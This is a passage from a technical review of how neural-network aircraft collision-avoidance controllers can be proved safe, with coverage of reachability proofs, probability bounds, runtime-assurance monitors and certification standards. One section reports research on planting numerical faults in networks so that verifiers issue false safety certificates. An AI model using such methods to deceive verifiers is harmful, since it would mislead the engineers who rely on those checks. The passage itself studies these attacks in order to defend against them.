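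The model also sets no limit on how fast either aircraft can climb, because it tracks only relative climb rates. Once the ownship has reached the advised relative climb rate, the strategy is to keep accelerating at $c$ in case the intruder does the same. At a quarter of gravity (about 8 ft/s²), 20 seconds of this adds 9,600 ft per minute to the ownship's climb rate. A real ownship would reach its top climb rate, and if the intruder's is higher, the guarantee is lost.

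Another version lets the intruder vary the horizontal closing speed at will between zero and a maximum $v_{max}$. The advisory must then be safe for every closing speed in that range. In the earlier example of a climb from level flight, a steady closing speed of 800 ft/s required a distance of about 4,900 ft. If the intruder can raise the closing speed to 1,200 ft/s, the required distance rises to about 7,200 ft. The closing speed cannot become negative, so the intruder cannot turn round and chase the ownship.

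Cleaveland and colleagues proved seven versions in KeYmaera X, including one for advisories that are safe for a limited time and can then be followed by another safe advisory. Each proof takes between 18 seconds and half an hour to check. In every version, the intruder cannot manoeuvre vertically and horizontally at once, and the ownship only climbs or descends.

The game theorem is also weaker in one respect. It guarantees only that a safe response exists, while the theorem by Jeannin and colleagues covers every pilot who complies with the advisory. An autopilot could fly the winning strategy, but a pilot who does only the minimum the displayed advisory requires may still have an NMAC if the intruder accelerates in the same direction. Designers would also have to check that their table or network issues only advisories that pass the test.

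### Pilots and intruders that respond at random

Worst-case analysis classes a controller as unsafe if any series of pilot responses that the model permits leads to an NMAC, even if that series has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC from each state, and tests the method on VerticalCAS.

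As in the earlier cell-based proof for VerticalCAS, ReluVal first finds every advisory possible in each cell. If a cell allows several advisories, the program splits it, down to a minimum size, so small cells are concentrated along the boundaries between advisories. To save time, the program first evaluates the network at a cell's corners and, if the advisories there differ, splits the cell without running ReluVal. The whole division took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

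The next step is probabilistic model checking, which works out the probability that a random process ever reaches a given set of states. Cells that overlap the NMAC zone receive the value 1. Every other cell $c$ receives

$$\bar P(c) = \max_{a \in A(c)} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(c,a)} \bar P(c').$$

Here $A(c)$ is the set of advisories possible in cell $c$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the aircraft responds in the $i$-th way. $C_i(c,a)$ contains all the cells the aircraft may reach with that response.

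Suppose an advisory has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they can lead to have bounds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40. The bound for this advisory is

$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.105.$$

If the cell also allows an advisory with a bound of 0.04, the cell's bound is still 0.105, even if the network gives the riskier advisory only in one corner. The true probability can't be higher than the cell's bound, but it may be much lower.

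In the model, the intruder accelerates upwards at an eighth of gravity, accelerates downwards at the same rate, or keeps its climb rate, each with a probability of one third. The ownship responds to the advisory from one second earlier. If that advisory was an alert, the ownship accelerates in the right direction 80% of the time and in the wrong direction the other 20%.

Katz and colleagues began with a simpler problem in which the intruder starts every step descending at 90 ft/s. The bounds below are for the worst cell 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The program splits a cell further when the cells it may lead to have bounds that differ by more than the threshold.

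| Further splitting | Cells | Time | Bound on NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 min | 0.0305 |
| Threshold 0.005, plus splits where the possible advisories differ in risk | 12 million | 106 min | 0.0268 |

The bound of 1.0 in the first row is uninformative because it holds for any controller. For the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that from every state 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation, the probability of an NMAC is at most 0.0605, or 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight. In the worst cell, the ownship is descending at nearly 100 ft/s towards an intruder about 660 ft below, which is descending more slowly. Early in the project, the method also exposed a mistake in how the networks had been generated.

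### A proved bound and a sampled estimate

Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each starting state they tested. If no run from a state ended in an NMAC, the $3/N$ rule would give an upper limit of 0.3% for that state, far below the proved 4.73%. But that limit would apply only to that state, with 95% confidence. The proved bound has no sampling error and also covers the states between the simulated ones. Conformal prediction covers only new runs drawn the same way as the old ones.

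Both methods depend on the same assumed response probabilities. The model draws the pilot's response independently each second, so the probability that a pilot accelerates the wrong way for five seconds is $0.2^5$, about 3 in 10,000. A real pilot who has misunderstood an advisory may well keep accelerating the wrong way for that long. If such mistakes are common, the real NMAC probability could exceed the proved bound.

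A bound of 0.0605, or about 6%, is too high to be reassuring for a real system. It is not comparable to the prototype's 1.451 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, because the bound applies to the worst starting state and the prototype's rate is an average over simulated traffic. An engineer could calculate a proved limit on the average by weighting each cell's bound by how often encounters start in that cell.

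Where pilot error rules out a guarantee of zero collisions, a proved upper bound on the probability of collision could replace it, provided that data support the model's probabilities and the bound is low enough. The bound should hold for every starting state, not just on average. In a model without randomness, the true probability from each state is either 0 or 1, so a bound below 1 for every state proves safety. The probability for the starting state of Bak and Tran's tail chase would be 1. A probability bound is little use against a pilot who intends to collide, because nobody knows how likely each hostile manoeuvre is.

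### Rounding in the computer

Finally, the computer running the controller departs from the model. Most verifiers analyze the controller as if it used exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after nearly every operation. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, so just above $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ it can store only even whole numbers.

Consider a toy controller that chooses the advisory with the lower score. The score for "strong left" is always 0.5, and the score for "clear of conflict" is

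$$\max(0,\; x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

Over the real numbers this equals $x$ for every input considered here, so a verifier would correctly prove that the advisory is "strong left" for all $x$ between 0.6 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum in the brackets rounds to 16,777,216, so the score becomes 0 and the controller reports "clear of conflict" over the whole range. With 64-bit numbers, or if the program cancels the two large constants before adding $x$, the advisory is right again. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses similar sums to show that the result depends on both the number format and the order of operations.

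Trained networks seldom contain huge constants that cancel, but rounding also affects ordinary components. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a common replacement for S-shaped sigmoid functions that takes less computation. SoftSign computes $x/(|x|+1)$, which in exact arithmetic always rises with $x$. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994.

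### Attacks on verified networks

Several research groups have turned such differences into attacks. Most of these attacks target image classifiers, where a verifier certifies that no image within a certain distance of a given one receives a different label. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for images that disproved such claims by a complete verifier. Other researchers exploited numerical errors inside the verifier. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but behave differently when a computer uses a particular precision or order of operations. These networks misled every verifier the group tested.

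In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined how much of this danger remains without an attacker. He tested a certifier that calculates exactly and whose code comes with a formal proof. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and his search found none among the test images at the distances that matter in practice. He then altered the weights of a network for handwritten digits so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while the network as computed with real numbers stayed almost the same. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

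For an honestly trained controller, rounding is probably a small risk that matters mainly where two advisories have nearly equal scores. This fits the results of Manino and colleagues, who translated networks from the verification competition into C code and reran the known counterexamples. For 206 of 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still worked. The risk is greater with a network from an untrusted supplier, because a proof over real numbers could miss a deliberately hidden fault.

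### Proofs about the code that runs

One remedy is to verify the program itself, including its arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time. Adding explicit code for the mathematical functions hardly helped.

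Murray takes a different route and adds a rounding allowance to a proof over real numbers. Let $m$ be the lead of the winning label's score over another label's, and let $L$ limit how fast that lead can change with the input. Over real numbers, the label is safe within a distance $\varepsilon$ if $m > L\varepsilon$. No such $L$ exists for the rounded network, because two inputs can be almost identical and still fall on different sides of a rounding step. The new condition is therefore

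$$m > L\varepsilon + D,$$

where $D$ bounds the effect of rounding on the lead, not only for the given input but for every input within $\varepsilon$ of it. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format.

The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it takes milliseconds per image. On the handwritten digits, the share of images both correctly labelled and certified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though using 64-bit arithmetic for the measurements raised it to 27.52%. If the network itself runs in 64-bit arithmetic, the check does not reduce the number of certificates. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the program that applies it has not been proved correct.

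The guarantee assumes that the computer rounds each operation in the standard way. Graphics processors may combine operations or add numbers in a varying order. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order can change from run to run.

A proof about whole encounters could include the same allowance. If rounding can change each score by at most $D$, the engineer treats as possible every advisory whose score is within $2D$ of the lowest. This makes the computed sets somewhat larger, but the proof then covers the code that runs. Bak and Tran's method doesn't need the allowance for the network, provided the aircraft's computer does exactly the same arithmetic as the search.

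### What each guarantee covers

| Form of guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical limit from simulation | Random encounters, on average | Independent draws from a realistic encounter model | Traffic that differs from the model |
| Proved output property | Every input in a region, at one moment | Usually arithmetic without rounding | Rounding that changes the advisory |
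| Forward reachability proof | Every encounter from a set of starting states, up to a horizon or until the sets repeat | The stated motion, sensors and intruder | A turn, delay or error outside the model |
| Backward search on a rounded controller | Every permitted start in the proved speed range | Rounding in flight, exact sensors, a straight-flying intruder, checks once a second | Flying the original networks, or an NMAC between checks |
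| Invariant | Every encounter that starts inside the set, for unlimited time | Every step obeys the model | A start outside the set, or one step that breaks the model |
| Bounded sensor error | Every sequence of errors within the limits, up to a horizon | Error limits that hold throughout | A single larger error |
| Hybrid-game proof | Every intruder manoeuvre within the limits | An ownship that can out-accelerate the intruder and follows a winning strategy | A more agile intruder, or a pilot who responds too weakly |
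| Proved probability bound | Every starting state, with random responses | Correct response probabilities | Mistakes that last longer or occur more often than assumed |
| Certificate that allows for rounding | Every input within a distance of a given one, as the computer evaluates it | Standard rounding of each operation | Hardware that combines or reorders operations |

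## Can the surrounding system make an unproved network safe?

An engineer who cannot prove that a network avoids every collision can instead keep its mistakes from doing harm by adding a component that checks each command and replaces the dangerous ones. The proof then covers that component and the motion of the aircraft, so the network can be any size or type.

### A monitor, a backup and a switch

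*Runtime assurance*, also called the Simplex architecture, combines an untrusted controller, here the network, with a trusted backup that can take over at any time. A monitor predicts what could happen if the aircraft followed the network's command, and a switch passes on either that command or the backup's. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues apply this approach to autonomous systems that rely on deep learning.

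The design is safe only if the backup can still avoid a collision whenever it takes over. Let $S$ be the set of states from which the backup avoids collisions for all future time. Let $F(s,a)$ contain every state the system may be in at the next check if it follows command $a$ from state $s$. The switch passes on the network's command $a_N$ only if

$$F(s,a_N) \subseteq S$$

and no collision can occur before the next check. Otherwise it passes on the backup's command.

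Suppose an encounter starts in $S$. If the monitor allows the network's command, the next state is in $S$ because the monitor checked that it would be. If the backup takes control instead, the next state is in $S$ because the backup could avoid a collision from the previous state and is now doing so. The system therefore never leaves $S$, which makes $S$ an invariant of the whole design. This argument doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it would also hold if the commands were random.

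The monitor has to look one step ahead. The car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so if the obstacle is 41 m away, a monitor that checks only the present state lets the network accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 38.99 m and the stopping distance is 40.80 m. The backup brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 4.3 m/s.

For climbs and descents, the theorem of Jeannin and colleagues already contains such a rule, the safe-region test for new advisories. An aircraft could run this test in flight on each advisory a network proposes, and keep the current advisory if the proposed one fails. If the current advisory is "clear of conflict", the monitor must order a climb or descent while one can still prevent a collision. Under the theorem's assumptions, even the six VerticalCAS networks that failed Teuber's check would then be safe to use in encounters that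 start in a safe region.

Nobody has derived such regions for the 45 prototype networks, which command turns, but a very simple monitor would have prevented some of their known collisions. Let the backup be straight flight. If the intruder also flies straight, with position $r$ and velocity $w$ relative to the ownship, and the two are closing, they will pass at a distance of

$$d = \frac{|r_x w_y - r_y w_x|}{|w|}.$$

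Before each advisory, the monitor calculates $d$ for the state one second later and allows the advisory only if $d$ stays above 500 ft. In Bak and Tran's tail chase, straight flight would have given a separation of 4,260 ft, so the encounter starts in $S$. The monitor would let the network turn the ownship towards the intruder's path for a while and then stop the turn. It would also prevent the collision of the fast ownship at a different altitude.

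In the other two published collisions, flying straight would also have ended in an NMAC, so the backup needs to include some turns, such as a weak right turn for two seconds followed by straight flight. To prove the backup safe over the whole operating range, an engineer would have to show that, for every permitted start, at least one manoeuvre from a fixed list works. This is still a large problem, but the proof no longer has to cover the networks.

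### A standard, and some experience in flight

The standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard for this design, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), helps applicants show an aviation authority that runtime assurance keeps an unmanned aircraft acceptably safe. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the untrusted part a "complex function", and its appendices include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network for flight control as examples.

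ASTM (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition to design-time assurance. A monitor disengages the complex function if it is not working correctly or is driving the aircraft toward an unsafe state. For a safety proof, the monitor must act before the aircraft reaches that state, so one appendix gives an example of a timing requirement. Graphics processors run large networks faster on average, but their delays vary a lot, so the backup must also cover advisories that arrive late.

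Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps that behavior from affecting safety. Ideally, engineers would prove the architecture correct by formal methods.

The best-known example in flight is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the untrusted controller is the human pilot. The system predicts whether a standard recovery manoeuvre would still clear the terrain and takes over at the last moment if the pilot has not acted. It has saved several pilots who had blacked out or become disoriented.

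NASA extended the idea to small drones between 2015 and 2017. Its version used several monitors, including ones for terrain and the limits of the permitted airspace, and had rules for when safety overrides the mission. An ASTM working group then turned the concept into F3269.

This experience supports the switching principle, but the ground is easier to avoid than another aircraft because it doesn't manoeuvre and its position is mapped.

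### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command even when a small correction would do. A *safety filter* makes the smallest correction instead. It needs a barrier function $B$, which is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. For a system with motion $\dot x = f(x)+g(x)u$ and a network that commands $u_N$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u \in \mathcal U}\; \lVert u-u_N\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(B(x)),$$

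where $\mathcal U$ contains the commands that the vehicle can carry out. If the network's command satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

Suppose a drone must stay out of a circle of radius 1 m, and the controller sets its velocity directly. With the circle's centre at the origin, let $B = x^2+y^2-1$ and $\alpha(B) = 0.5B$. At the point (2, 0), $B$ is 3 and its gradient is (4, 0), so the condition becomes

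$$4u_x \ge -1.5, \quad\text{or}\quad u_x \ge -0.375.$$

The network commands (−1, 0.5), which means 1 m/s towards the centre and 0.5 m/s sideways. The nearest permitted command is (−0.375, 0.5). The drone approaches more slowly, and its sideways motion doesn't change.

The result depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha(B) = 2B$, the limit at this point would be −1.5 m/s and the filter would do nothing yet. Both versions keep the drone out of the circle, but the first starts to interfere much earlier. Filters also make larger changes when a controller has only five advisories, because they can't weaken a turn slightly and can only replace it with another advisory.

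### Building the filter into the network

A network trained without a filter may keep outputting commands that the filter has to change. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore make the correction the last layer of the network and train the two together.

At a given state, the barrier condition and the limits on the commands are linear inequalities in $u$. If the network's proposed command satisfies them all, the last layer outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer projects the command onto the boundary of each constraint and onto each intersection of $m$ boundaries, where $m$ is the number of control inputs. It discards every candidate that violates another constraint and outputs the remaining one closest to the network's proposal. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate satisfies every constraint whenever a permitted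 command exists. An earlier version of the layer used intersections of every size up to $m$. With ten constraints and three inputs, the new version has at most 130 candidates instead of 175.

A second network learns how fast $B$ may fall in each state, a limit that engineers otherwise set by hand. The limit is always zero at the edge of the safe set, so this learning cannot remove the protection there.

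In the first simulation, a point vehicle had to reach a goal among three obstacles. A network trained only with a penalty for violations still broke the constraints in 2.67% of the test cases, while the new network broke none. The new network's deviation score, which measures how far its commands departed from those of an unsafe reference controller, averaged 226 over five training runs. An ordinary filter scored 379 with a well-chosen $\alpha$. A cautious $\alpha$ raised the filter's score to 1,095 and kept the vehicle from reaching the goal. The new network also took about a sixth less time to run than the well-tuned filter.

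In one example, the vehicle with an ordinary network and a filter got stuck in a gap between obstacles because the filter intervened too late, while the vehicle with the new network went around the gap. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a fixed-wing aircraft with seven state variables near forbidden airspace and again found no violations.

The absence of violations follows from the construction, so the simulations mainly show how well the vehicles perform. The guarantee requires an exact model of the motion and at least one permitted command in every state, whatever rate the second network has learned. It also requires a valid barrier function, which the researchers assume is given, although finding one is the hard part for aircraft.

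### Networks where they match the table

For ACAS Xu, the original table offers another kind of backup. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses the networks only where a verifier has shown that they agree with the table, and uses stored data from the table everywhere else.

They divide the state space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table. In each box, they compare the advisories that the network can give anywhere inside with those that the table gives at the corners:

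$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(\text{box}) \subseteq \text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(\text{box}).$$

A fast verifier, DeepPoly, first bounds the network's outputs on every box. Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet, then check the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle. Any box that fails the check or remains undecided goes into a "safety net" with its table data. In flight, a program checks whether the current state lies in a stored box and runs the network only if the state is outside all of them. Unlike a runtime-assurance monitor, this program doesn't predict motion.

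The check covers the continuous states inside each box, whereas the later Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues guarantee agreement only at grid points. In about 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, so a network that passes must give that advisory. In the other boxes, the network may give any of the advisories at the corners, which can include both a left and a right turn.

The full tables take up about 4 GB. Later papers differ on the hybrid's size. Christensen and colleagues report 122 to 218 MB for the networks and less than 0.2 MB for the stored boxes, while Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, put the total at about 65 MB. The hybrid therefore saves roughly 95 to 98% of the memory.

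The verification covers only aircraft at the same altitude and one pair of speeds, 438 ft/s for the ownship and 414 ft/s for the intruder. This makes 304,000 boxes, which the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours to check, depending on the network. The full range of speeds has 121 times as many boxes, so the same computer would need eight months or more. Damour and colleagues chose these speeds because they are usually the worst case and slower aircraft mostly receive similar advisories. Those reasons are a weak basis for extending the result to other speeds, since many of the prototype's known collisions involve an ownship far slower than the intruder.

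The check proves only agreement with the table, so the hybrid inherits any collisions that the table causes. Boniol and colleagues found that the tables violate some of the ten properties from *Reluplex*. Property 5, for instance, fails in two of the five tables.

Their paper also raises the question of whether ACAS Xu needs a network at all. A *binary decision diagram* stores a function as a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the bits of its input, and shares any parts that several paths have in common. Neighbouring states usually get the same advisory, so many parts can be shared. This shrinks each of the five tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. The five diagrams take up about 12 MB in total and return the tables' advisories at every grid point. Looking up an advisory on a small embedded computer takes a few microseconds on average.

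Boniol and colleagues tested five of the prototype networks against these tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of the states where it commands a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94% agreement for turns. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tables, since these have about 450 million states, compared with 120 million in the table Julian's team used.

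The diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores when there are several intruders, because it combines the scores to choose one advisory for all the intruders. For a single intruder, though, the diagrams remove the main reason for using a network, which was to save memory.

### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A safety proof can stop holding when a system's surroundings change. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a controller with a proved barrier network when it meets an obstacle that the proof did not include. They draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old controller and barrier outside the box, and look for a new barrier inside it.

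The first step is to try changing only the last layer of the barrier network. That layer is linear, so the new barrier has the form $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the output of the earlier layers and only the weights $w$ are unknown. The barrier conditions at each point of a grid are then linear inequalities in $w$, and a linear program can solve them together. Extra margins cover the states between grid points, but they rely on the controller's commands changing smoothly, as Lv and colleagues assume. This argument fails for abrupt advisories.

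If no suitable weights exist, the method also adjusts the controller inside the box, and as a last resort it retrains both the barrier and the controller there. Finally, it checks that the old and new barriers fit together wherever the system crosses the edge of the box.

On four small control problems with five new obstacles each, every repair succeeded. Repairs for the second and third obstacles took 11 to 86 seconds each, but the repair for the first obstacle in a pendulum problem took more than 15 minutes. Lv and colleagues report that repair is 17.3 times as fast as retraining everything. That figure is an average over the only three cases in which full retraining finished within two hours, with speedups ranging from about 3.5 to 26. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

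The proof doesn't cover the system while the repair is running, so the vehicle has to stop or stay away from the obstacle during that time. A robot in a mine can do that. It is harder for aircraft, because the obstacle is also moving and two aircraft that meet head-on at full speed have about 25 seconds from first detection.

### Weak points of the monitor

A monitor is reliable only if its model and sensors are. The straight-flight monitor would fail if the intruder turned towards the ownship just after the monitor had allowed a turn. Allowing for such turns makes $S$ smaller, and $S$ may be empty if the intruder is faster and hostile. If the network and the monitor use the same faulty radar data, both can be wrong. The machine-learning example in F3269 therefore distinguishes assured from unassured data.

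A trustworthy backup leaves the network less to do in an aircraft than in a car. A car's backup can be as crude as full braking, and the network provides a comfortable ride the rest of the time. An aircraft's backup must itself avoid collisions, which is much of the network's job. The network is still useful for keeping alerts rare and turns gentle, which are goals designers optimise ACAS X for. The backup is easier to prove safe because it doesn't have to meet those goals.

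Correcting a controller's actions frequently can take more computing time than repairing the controller. Lv and colleagues compared their repairs with a shield, a monitor that corrects unsafe actions as they arise. On one of their problems with three new obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs, or nearly seven times per run. The shielded runs took 573 seconds of computing time in total, and 97% of them succeeded. The repaired controller took 96 seconds, including the repairs, and succeeded in every run. The comparison favours repair because the obstacles stayed in place. Lv and colleagues consider shielding the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears.

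Dense traffic is harder to handle. Suppose one intruder leaves the ownship only left turns and another leaves it only right turns. Each barrier condition can be satisfied on its own, but no command satisfies both, so the filter has no safe command to give. Unlike a car or a hovering drone, a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop. To keep the guarantee, the monitor must define $S$ for all nearby aircraft together and act while some maneuver still avoids all of them. The number of state variables then grows with every intruder, and in crowded airspace there may be no such maneuver when a new aircraft comes into range.

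A monitor's intervention can also create a conflict. Suppose two aircraft meet head-on, each with a monitor proved safe on the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. The northbound aircraft turns right and the southbound one turns left, so both veer east and may still collide. Both proofs are correct, but they don't cover this case because both aircraft turned. The designers would have to coordinate the two systems and prove them safe as a pair.

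## What evidence do regulators accept, in aviation and elsewhere?

Aviation authorities accepted ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large crewed aircraft, without a proof that it prevents every collision. They relied on an agreed performance standard, extensive simulation, a modest number of test flights, and monitoring in service.

### How ACAS X gained acceptance

According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, the approval process starts in committees of two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. There, regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers agree on minimum performance standards. For ACAS X, these standards include the decision logic as computer code. The design team reported safety and alert rates to the committees as the work went on, and other groups ran their own evaluations. Tuning the logic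 took 15 months of repeated simulation and adjustment.

The main safety measure was the risk ratio. In Annex 10 to its founding convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) limits this ratio to 0.18 if the intruder carries no collision-avoidance system, and to 0.04 if both aircraft carry one and both pilots follow it. In the first case, up to 18 of every 100 collisions that would otherwise happen may remain, including any that the system causes. The prototype networks had a risk ratio of roughly 0.005 in Bak and Tran's level-flight encounters. Those encounters were an artificial mix of traffic, and ICAO's limits apply to a standard encounter model, but a controller with known collisions could clearly meet such a limit.

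The ACAS Xa flight tests checked whether the simulator matched reality and what pilots thought of the alerts. Katz and colleagues say that such flights are not meant to demonstrate safety performance. In two campaigns, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, all with geometries that let the crews keep a safe distance. Even if these had been random draws from real traffic, 279 encounters without a collision would only have shown that the collision rate was below about 1%. The flights also exposed several problems, which the team then fixed. In the next stage, ordinary line pilots flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

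The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then issued an order setting out how manufacturers should build compliant units, and each installation on an aircraft type needs its own approval. After approval, authorities look for faults by collecting the messages that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast whenever they command a manoeuvre. The ACAS X developers used years of such data on TCAS to learn where needless alerts came from.

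Large jets now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, according to Katz and colleagues, and fly about 75 million hours a year. That record reflects air traffic control and airspace design as well as collision avoidance, so it is a limited test of any one system. A system can also work as intended without preventing a collision. When a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, the collision-avoidance system TCAS performed as intended. TCAS does not command manoeuvres close to the ground, so its standard did not require it to prevent that collision.

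### One failure in a billion hours

For aircraft systems in general, regulators use a numerical target. A failure that would be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable", which the guidance for large aircraft interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. European guidance explains where the number comes from. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. The regulators assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance among them:

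$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The target therefore applies to each kind of failure separately. It works well for hardware, since engineers can measure how often a pump fails and multiply the probabilities for independent pumps. Software gives a wrong result whenever it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, rather than because it has worn out, and testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The fleet of large jets would need to fly for 40 years without a failure to support that claim at 95% confidence.

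Aviation regulators accept evidence about how the software was developed. RTCA published the standard for this, DO-178C, in 2011. The worst effect a failure could have determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not establish its failure rate.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
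|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No coverage of the code required |

Developers write requirements, derive tests from them, and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. For the rule "if the intruder is close and approaching, alert", three tests are enough at Level A, because they show that each condition can change the outcome by itself: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. Code that no test reaches is a sign that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

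A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof. The method must be sound, and the developer must justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the compiled program preserves the proved property. Some tests on the real hardware are still required. Airbus replaced some tests of small software units with proofs on the A380 before the supplement appeared.

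Aviation regulators thus accept proof but do not require it. Proof for a neural network faces two obstacles. First, a verifier that replaces tests needs its own evidence of reliability, and some verifiers still make mistakes on the ACAS Xu problems. Second, DO-333 covers proofs that software meets its requirements, so someone must first write requirements that are enough to prevent a collision. The safe regions for climbs and descents could serve as such requirements, but most of the ten properties in *Reluplex* could not.

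### Why covering the code does not cover the behaviour

The code that evaluates a prototype network's neurons is short, and its only decision is whether a sum is negative. A single input that turns one neuron on and another off executes all of the code and takes both branches. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can achieve 100% coverage, so coverage no longer distinguishes good testing from bad.

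Training sets a neural network's weights, which determine its behaviour. Nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight, and an engineer who reads one cannot tell what it is for. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, add that unintended behaviour in unusual conditions is hard to detect, and that a network trained on powerful computers may behave slightly differently on the smaller ones in an aircraft.

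Even without a neural network, the behaviour of ACAS X depends largely on data rather than code, since its program mostly interpolates between numbers in a lookup table and those numbers determine the advisory. Regulators could accept the table partly because the committees evaluated a single version and every manufacturer loads that version. A standards body could publish a set of network weights in the same way. However, the table has the advantage that each number comes from an explicit calculation at a known state, which an engineer can repeat. A network's output between training points has no such derivation.

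### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its expectations in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. EASA reports that it already applies the first two papers in certification projects, through special conditions for individual products.

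The central idea is *learning assurance*. Since developers cannot trace a network's behaviour to written requirements, they must show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the trained network performs well enough on data not used in training. They begin by defining the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the network is meant to work. For the prototype, this would include the ranges of distance, angle and speed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for these definitions, because developers have had little guidance on writing them.

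Three kinds of evidence matter most here:

- **Generalisation.** Objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, meaning a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data.
- **Robustness.** Developers must show that the network tolerates noise and small changes in its inputs, and examine how it behaves in abnormal conditions.
- **Formal methods.** EASA is exploring them as one acceptable way to meet its objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention them alongside runtime monitors and automatically generated tests, so proof is an option here too.

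A generalisation bound is usually a statement about averages. In its simplest form, if a network gives a wrong advisory in a fraction $\hat e$ of $n$ independent test states, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e \;\le\; \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

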